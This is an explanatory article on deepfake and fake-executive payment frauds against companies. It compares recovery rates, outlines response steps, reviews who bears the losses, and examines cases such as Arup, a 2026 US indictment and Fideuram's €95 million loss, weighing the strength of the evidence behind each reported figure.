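The American rates are much higher mainly because they leave out cases with little chance of recovery. The FBI counts only the transfers it tried to freeze, and it doesn't try to freeze all of them. In 2019 it required an international transfer to be at least US$50,000 and no more than 72 hours old, with a recall already under way, according to *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019) from ALTA, a trade association for title insurers. Singapore's figures cover every reported scam, including those that victims noticed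 months later. A company that reports a large bank transfer within a day probably has better odds than 24%, but nobody publishes a rate for such cases.

Hong Kong doesn't publish a recovery rate. The Hong Kong Police Force's *Operations*, part of its review of 2025, reports HK$2.09 billion intercepted in 1,552 cases, and the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* (2026) puts the year's fraud losses at about HK$8.1 billion. The intercepted money equals about 26% of those losses, but it may include sums stolen from foreign victims, whose losses would not necessarily be in the Hong Kong total.

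All of these figures measure how much money was frozen. In July 2026 Singapore's home affairs minister told parliament that the government does not track how much money goes back to scam victims, partly because criminals mix it with money from other crimes (Ministry of Home Affairs' *Amount of recovered and reimbursed to scam victims each year* (2026)). For all types of crime combined, Singapore seized S$6 billion between January 2019 and June 2024 and returned S$416 million, or 7%, to victims, according to the Government of Singapore's *National Asset Recovery Strategy 2024* (2024). Most of the rest was still held pending investigations or court cases, so the final share should be higher.

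### What to do in the first hours

A company that discovers a fraudulent payment should take these steps in order, with a second person starting on the police report while the first is still talking to the bank:

1. **Call the company's bank** on a number already on file. Ask it to block any payment that hasn't gone out, recall the one that has, and prepare an indemnity for the receiving bank.
2. **Report the fraud to the police**, with the amount, time, payment reference and both account numbers. In the United States, this means filing a complaint with the Internet Crime Complaint Center as well.
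3. **Notify the receiving bank in writing.** A Hong Kong bank that knows of a fraud and still lets the money go may have to repay it, according to Tanner De Witt.
4. **Stop replying to the scammers**, without accusing them. An accusation could prompt them to move the money.
5. **Save the evidence.** Export the chats before the other side deletes them, and keep phone numbers, call logs, original emails, the meeting link, any secrecy agreement and any recording. Nobody should wipe or replace the phone involved.
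6. **Warn the real executives and everyone who can make payments**, because the scammers may already be talking to a colleague.
7. **Hire a lawyer where the money has gone.** A court there can order the account holder not to move it and the bank to reveal where it went.
8. **Tell the insurer** the same day, since a policy may set a deadline.

Timothy Loh, a Hong Kong law firm, warns companies against waiting for an internal investigation, or for the bank or police to act, before they contact lawyers. The company can investigate later. Employees who are embarrassed or afraid of being sacked may be especially tempted to find out what happened before calling anyone, so the company will get faster reports if employees know that owning up quickly won't count against them.

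The police report is worth making even when the bank is already trying to help. In August 2025 home buyers in the United States sent more than US$449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers. They told their bank, and their real lawyers tried to reach the receiving bank, without success. After the buyers filed a complaint, the FBI contacted the receiving bank and learned that the full amount was still there, on hold.

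Reporting a fraud can also protect the next victim. In March 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze an account that had received US$1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. When a city government in Oregon sent more than US$6 million to the same account a month later, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank was able to recall it.

### Who bears the rest

A company usually bears any loss it can't recover, because its own employee told the bank to pay. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a payment its customer has authorised, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into authorising it. But the bank must hold back if it has reasonable grounds to think that someone acting for the customer is trying to defraud the customer. Lawyers call this the Quincecare duty, and a Chambers and Partners guide to Hong Kong law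 mentions it as a possible claim for fraud victims.

The duty clearly covers a finance director stealing from the company. It is much harder to apply to an honest director who believes he is following the chief executive's orders, unless he has no authority to make the payment. The UK ruling doesn't bind courts in Singapore, though they often consider English banking cases. American law doesn't help companies much more, since it gives them few rights to reverse a wire transfer, according to Law360's *Strategies For Wire Fraud Prevention As Risk Is On The Rise*.

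Reimbursement schemes mostly protect individuals. The UK rules that took effect in October 2024 require banks to refund victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim. They cover only payments within the UK by consumers, small charities, and businesses with fewer than 10 employees and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets. Multinationals are too big to qualify, as are most companies with a finance director. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, introduced in December 2024, makes banks and phone companies pay for some phishing losses. It covers individuals and sole traders whose money was taken without their authority, so the finance director's company would not have qualified, both because it was a company and because the director authorised the payment.

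Insurance may cover more, but a policy's highest limit may not apply. Many crime and cyber policies have a high limit for theft by hackers who move money themselves and a much lower one for "social engineering", in which a deceived employee sends it. Mississippi Silicon Holdings, an American manufacturer, had a policy that covered up to US$1 million for the first and US$100,000 for the second. After scammers posing as a supplier got it to send just over US$1 million, a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the insurer owed only US$100,000, because the company's employees had knowingly approved the transfers.

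Under the same limit, the company in Singapore could have claimed about a fifth of what it sent if police had not frozen any of the money. Some policies also cover a loss only if the employee made a call-back check before sending the money.

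## What companies have lost to fake executives

News reports can give very different figures for the same fraud without any of them being false. In Singapore, the scammers asked the finance director for about US$1.9 million in all. He sent about US$499,000, and his company may have lost nothing in the end, because police froze the whole sum. Four questions help a reader work out what a published figure means:

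1. Did the criminals only demand the money, did the company send it, or did the company finally lose it?
2. Has anyone shown that the criminals used AI, or only alleged it?
3. Who did the counting?
4. What else does the total include?

A company may lose none of the money that fraudsters demand. The fraudsters who imitated executives at Ferrari, WPP and DNB Bank got no money, and nobody has reported a loss at Evoke.

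It is harder to confirm that a scammer used AI than that a victim paid. A bank transfer leaves a record, but a phone call usually doesn't, and a victim who remembers that the voice sounded right may have heard a clone or a good mimic. Victims may also prefer to blame AI, because being fooled by a perfect copy is less embarrassing than being fooled by a text message from an unknown number.

Loss figures often come from people with an interest in the result. Police tend to publicise cases in which they froze a lot of money, prosecutors give sums that no court has yet tested, and companies that sell deepfake detection benefit from frightening totals. The figures may still be right, but these interests suggest which way an error would probably go.

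### Arup in Hong Kong, 2024

The case most often compared with Singapore's became public in February 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering company Arup received a message, seemingly from the company's UK-based chief financial officer, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video conference in which the CFO and several colleagues appeared to be present. After the call, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts.

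Retellings sometimes misidentify the victim. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), for example, describes the victim as a financial institution.

The evidence for AI use is stronger than in most such cases. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage and had hardly interacted with the employee. Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

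Arup sent the HK$200 million, and there seems to be no public report of any recovery, so its net loss may be the same. That is about 51 times what the company in Singapore sent, but the deception was very similar. In both cases, a message from a fake CFO was followed by a video call that overcame any doubts. Timing may explain the difference in recovery. The finance director in Singapore called his bank the day after he paid, while the Arup employee discovered the fraud only when checking with head office, after all 15 transfers had gone out.

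### The US indictment of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. The three allegedly took more than US$129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026, according to *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (ABC News, 2026).

The alleged method resembles the one used in Singapore. The group would use AI to imitate the chief executive's voice or image on calls and tell an employee that the company needed help with a confidential transaction. The fake chief executive would direct the employee to lawyers at a large international firm, whom the group also imitated. The group would then tell the employee to wire money to an account its members controlled. One of the accused allegedly worked from the handwritten "Lawyer Call" script.

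Prosecutors described six of the victims without naming them.

| Victim's business and headquarters | Amount allegedly stolen |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | US$11.6 million |
| Pet food company, Florida | US$5.2 million |
| Hospital system, Missouri | US$4.8 million |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | US$4.6 million |
| Hospital system, California | US$3.0 million |
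| Bank, Rhode Island | US$2.7 million |

These sums add up to about US$31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged US$129 million total. The rest came from other victims. The total is best treated as the amount allegedly sent, because ABC News mentions no recovery and some of the companies may have got money back through their banks.

Two of the six organizations on the list are hospital systems and one makes pet food, so fake executives are not only a danger to banks and multinationals with famous chief executives.

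The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* (2026), which offers a rare hint about how often such frauds succeed. The six victims lost US$5.3 million each on average. If the others lost about as much, there were roughly 24 victims, or about 1% of 2,000 targets. Even that success rate could have made the group a fortune. The estimate is very rough, because prosecutors may have picked out the largest losses, "thousands" could mean far more than 2,000, and a company may count as a target even if the group only looked up its staff.

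The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence", or "SI", where news reports use "artificial intelligence". ABC News replaced the term when it quoted US Attorney Jamie McDonald, whose statement in the release begins "SI technology offers tremendous potential". A reader who searches for both terms could therefore count the case twice. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, which the alleged scheme did not require, since criminals could already buy tools for copying voices and faces.

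The release also gives two totals, US$129 million in its headline and "more than $100 million" in its text. The totals are compatible, and the first is more precise.

The charges, which include conspiracy, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, carry sentences of up to 20 years. Authorities arrested Soall in Spain on 17 June 2026, Hazan in Spain on 5 August and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom on 7 September. When the Justice Department announced the case, its requests to extradite all three were pending. Hazan has a 2008 conviction for conspiracy to commit bank fraud, but that is not evidence about the new charges. No court has tested the claims that the group used AI or that these three people ran the scheme.

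### Fideuram's €95 million

In February 2026, Fideuram sent about €95 million (US$108 million) to fraudsters' accounts abroad. Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender, and manages about €450 billion. The newspaper Corriere della Sera revealed the fraud on 25 September, and much of the other coverage repeats its account.

*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives the most detailed chronology, citing a seizure decree from a Milan court. This second-hand account needs some caution, but La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives the same dates and the same figure for the money still missing.

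On 23 February Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. Molesini noticed that the number was not the one he had for Messina, but the message's familiar tone and details persuaded him. The impostor wanted urgent payments for a secret deal abroad and said they had to go through Fideuram. According to Williams, the reason given was to prevent a leak, while Il Post reports that it was a technical problem at Intesa.

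A man then called Molesini, claiming to be Paolo Nastasi, the managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. The real Nastasi had nothing to do with the fraud. The impostor asked for a signed confidentiality agreement and sent a power of attorney that seemed to come from Intesa's top management, followed by 11 payment instructions on the law firm's letterhead.

Posing as Fideuram's chief executive, the fraudsters also sent a WhatsApp message to its head of finance and treasury, who would have to make the payments. They told him that Molesini would soon ask for urgent and confidential transfers. When Molesini did ask, the request seemed to confirm the message. Both senior bankers were relying on a story from the same criminals, so a second approver would have helped only by calling one of the real chief executives.

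#### What came back

The first transfer left on the day of the first message. Six more followed on 24 February and four on 25 February. The table uses the sums Williams gives from the decree, with the totals for Portugal calculated by subtraction.

| Recipients | Sent | Returned | Blocked | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese companies, 23–24 February | €52.6 million | none | €13.1 million | €39.5 million |
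| A company with an account in Hong Kong, 25 February | €42.6 million | €42.6 million | none | none |
| Total | €95.2 million | €42.6 million | €13.1 million | €39.5 million |

If these figures are right, more than half the money went first to Portuguese companies. But Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) states that the transfers went mainly to China and Hong Kong, as do several Italian reports.

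The only payments recovered in full were the last ones, which Fideuram sent to Hong Kong on 25 February. That same day, the Portuguese bank BPI told Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. By then, the money sent to Portugal had been there for a day or two, and most of it had already moved through foreign accounts and payment companies to cryptocurrency platforms.

Accounts differ on who raised the alarm. The sources who spoke to Reuters credited Fideuram with detecting the irregularities, and il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) credits its internal controls. Williams writes that the warning from BPI came first and the internal checks followed. The order matters for judging Fideuram's controls, because Fideuram was lucky if it depended on the recipient's bank to spot the fraud.

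Reports also differ on the final loss. Reuters' sources said about €53 million had been recovered and some €36 million was missing, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. Il Giornale's later *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) puts the recovery at €59 million, apparently by subtracting €36 million from €95 million. The €39.5 million figure for the missing money is more convincing because it fits the individual payments.

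Most of these reports also count the blocked Portuguese money as recovered. A Milan judge froze it in May, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026), but none of the reports describes Fideuram receiving it. Until it does, the net loss is about €52.6 million, which would fall to about €39.5 million if all the blocked money were returned.

In its results for the first half of 2026, Fideuram recorded €38 million of charges unrelated to ordinary business, compared with none a year earlier, according to Zazoom's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026), which summarizes an article in the newspaper La Verità. The summary attributes the charges to the fraud. If that is correct, the bank probably expects to recover the Portuguese money.

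#### Whether the fraudsters used a deepfake

The reported deepfake was a clone of the lawyer's voice. Nobody has described a fake video, and whoever impersonated Messina seems to have communicated only in writing, so headlines about an AI-generated chief executive would be wrong.

Molesini knew Nastasi and thought he recognised his voice, according to the accounts based on Corriere della Sera. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the callers had used AI to copy it. Imitating someone the victim knows is harder than posing as a stranger, which the fake lawyer in Singapore presumably did.

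The fraudsters reportedly cloned a voice, but the public evidence is too thin to prove it. Nobody has published a recording or a technical analysis, and Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. Williams's account of the decree describes an impostor using the lawyer's name but doesn't mention a clone in retelling the events. Investigators may have good evidence that they have not released.

It is also hard to know how much the cloned voice contributed to the fraud. Molesini already took the deal seriously because of the WhatsApp message, and the documents and the message to the head of finance gave him more reasons to go ahead. A call to Messina's usual number would have exposed the fraud, however good the clone was.

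Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and is not under investigation. The only known suspect is a 48-year-old Israeli citizen, although Sky TG24 warns that this identity may be false. Williams reports that investigators traced at least US$4,260 in cryptocurrency, a tiny part of the missing money, to an online casino account under that identity.

Milan prosecutors are investigating two other bank frauds that reportedly involved cloned voices. In May 2026 a manager at one bank authorised payments of about €24 million. The money passed through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain before investigators recovered part of it in Barcelona. A smaller bank sent about €2 million, some of which was found in Croatia. La Stampa identifies the two banks as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. According to il Giornale, prosecutors have not linked the three inquiries. These two sums are also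 the amounts sent, and the final losses are still unknown.

### The cases side by side

The table adds the fake-chairman fraud of April 2026, in which the scammers apparently needed no deepfake, as a comparison.

| Case | Amount sent | Amount recovered | Evidence that the criminals used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | US$25.6 million | None reported | Strong: police described how the fraudsters made the video, and Arup confirmed fake voices and images |
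| Finance director, Singapore, 2025 | US$499,000 | Police froze all of it; no public report of its return | Fairly strong: police state it but do not explain how they know |
| US indictment, 2024–2026 | More than US$129 million (alleged) | None reported | Untested: prosecutors allege it |
| Fideuram, Italy, 2026 | €95.2 million (about US$108 million) | €42.6 million returned and €13.1 million blocked | Moderate: press reports, partly from unnamed sources |
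| Fake chairman, Singapore, 2026 | US$36.3 million | Police secured about US$20.8 million | None published |

The evidence that AI was used is weaker for the largest losses, partly because the two biggest cases are recent and still before investigators or courts. That evidence may improve. Arup's is still the best-documented large loss to a deepfake, and it happened nearly three years ago.

Companies can lose large sums to fraud without AI being involved. The fake chairman got more than the fraudsters who deceived Arup. Il Giornale mentions that the engineering group Maire Tecnimont lost €18 million to an earlier fraud, and presents the cloned voice at Fideuram as new by comparison. The size of a loss probably depends more on how much money an employee can send, and how quickly, than on the quality of the fake. Fideuram could move €95 million in three days because sums of that size are normal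 for it.

Adding up the rows would be a mistake because one is an allegation and two could conceivably include some of the same money. The Fideuram fraud took place in the last month of the alleged US scheme and followed a similar pattern. The US total could include part of what Fideuram sent, but not all of it, because the six described victims leave only about US$97 million for everyone else. Neither Reuters nor ABC News connects the cases, and none of the three people charged in New York is 48, the age of the Italian suspect, but this doesn't rule out an overlap.

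The average loss in the table would also be far too high an estimate of the typical company's loss, because large frauds are more likely to become news.

### National totals and forecasts

The Guardian's February 2026 article mentioned the two company cases close to an estimate that UK consumers had lost £9.4 billion to fraud. That figure does not measure the cost of deepfakes, because it covers fraud of every kind, including scams that involve no AI. It also leaves out companies' losses, so it excludes the loss in Singapore, the others in the table, and the US$11.6 million that the British financial technology company allegedly lost.

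The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* gives a more relevant figure, just over US$3 billion in reported losses from business email compromise in 2025. That total also includes money lost to fake suppliers and to criminals posing as a home buyer's lawyer. Victims report the amounts, often soon after paying, so the total is probably closer to the amount sent than to the loss after recoveries.

The FBI now counts complaints that mention AI separately. Losses in these complaints came to about US$893 million across all types of internet crime in 2025, but only about US$30 million of that was from business email compromise. By this count, AI played a part in about 1% of the money lost to business email compromise.

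That share is probably too low, because it counts only cases in which victims knew that the criminals used AI and said so in the complaint. A victim of a good voice clone may never find out. If the November indictment is accurate, a single group took more than US$120 million from companies in about 20 months, compared with the US$30 million the FBI recorded. The two figures don't directly conflict, because some of those companies were outside the United States, and others may not have filed a complaint with the FBI or may have lost their money in another year. But even if the true losses from frauds using AI were ten times what the FBI recorded, about 90% of all the losses would have come from frauds without AI.

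Forecast totals can also include losses unrelated to deepfakes. The consultancy Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could help push fraud losses in the United States from US$12.3 billion in 2023 to US$40 billion by 2027. The starting figure is almost the same as the US$12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for internet crime of all kinds in 2023. Most of that was investment fraud and other scams, many of which didn't involve AI. Articles about deepfakes nevertheless often attribute the whole US$40 billion to deepfakes. Losses could reach that total even if no company received another fake video call, for instance if cryptocurrency investment scams kept growing.

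Deloitte's forecast includes a starting amount and a date, while many vendors' forecasts give only a percentage. The nearly 500% rise in deepfake identity fraud that Security Management reported for 2026 came from a company that sells identity checks. The figure covers identity fraud, which includes people opening accounts under false names. It can't be converted into a loss without knowing the starting number of cases and how much each one cost.
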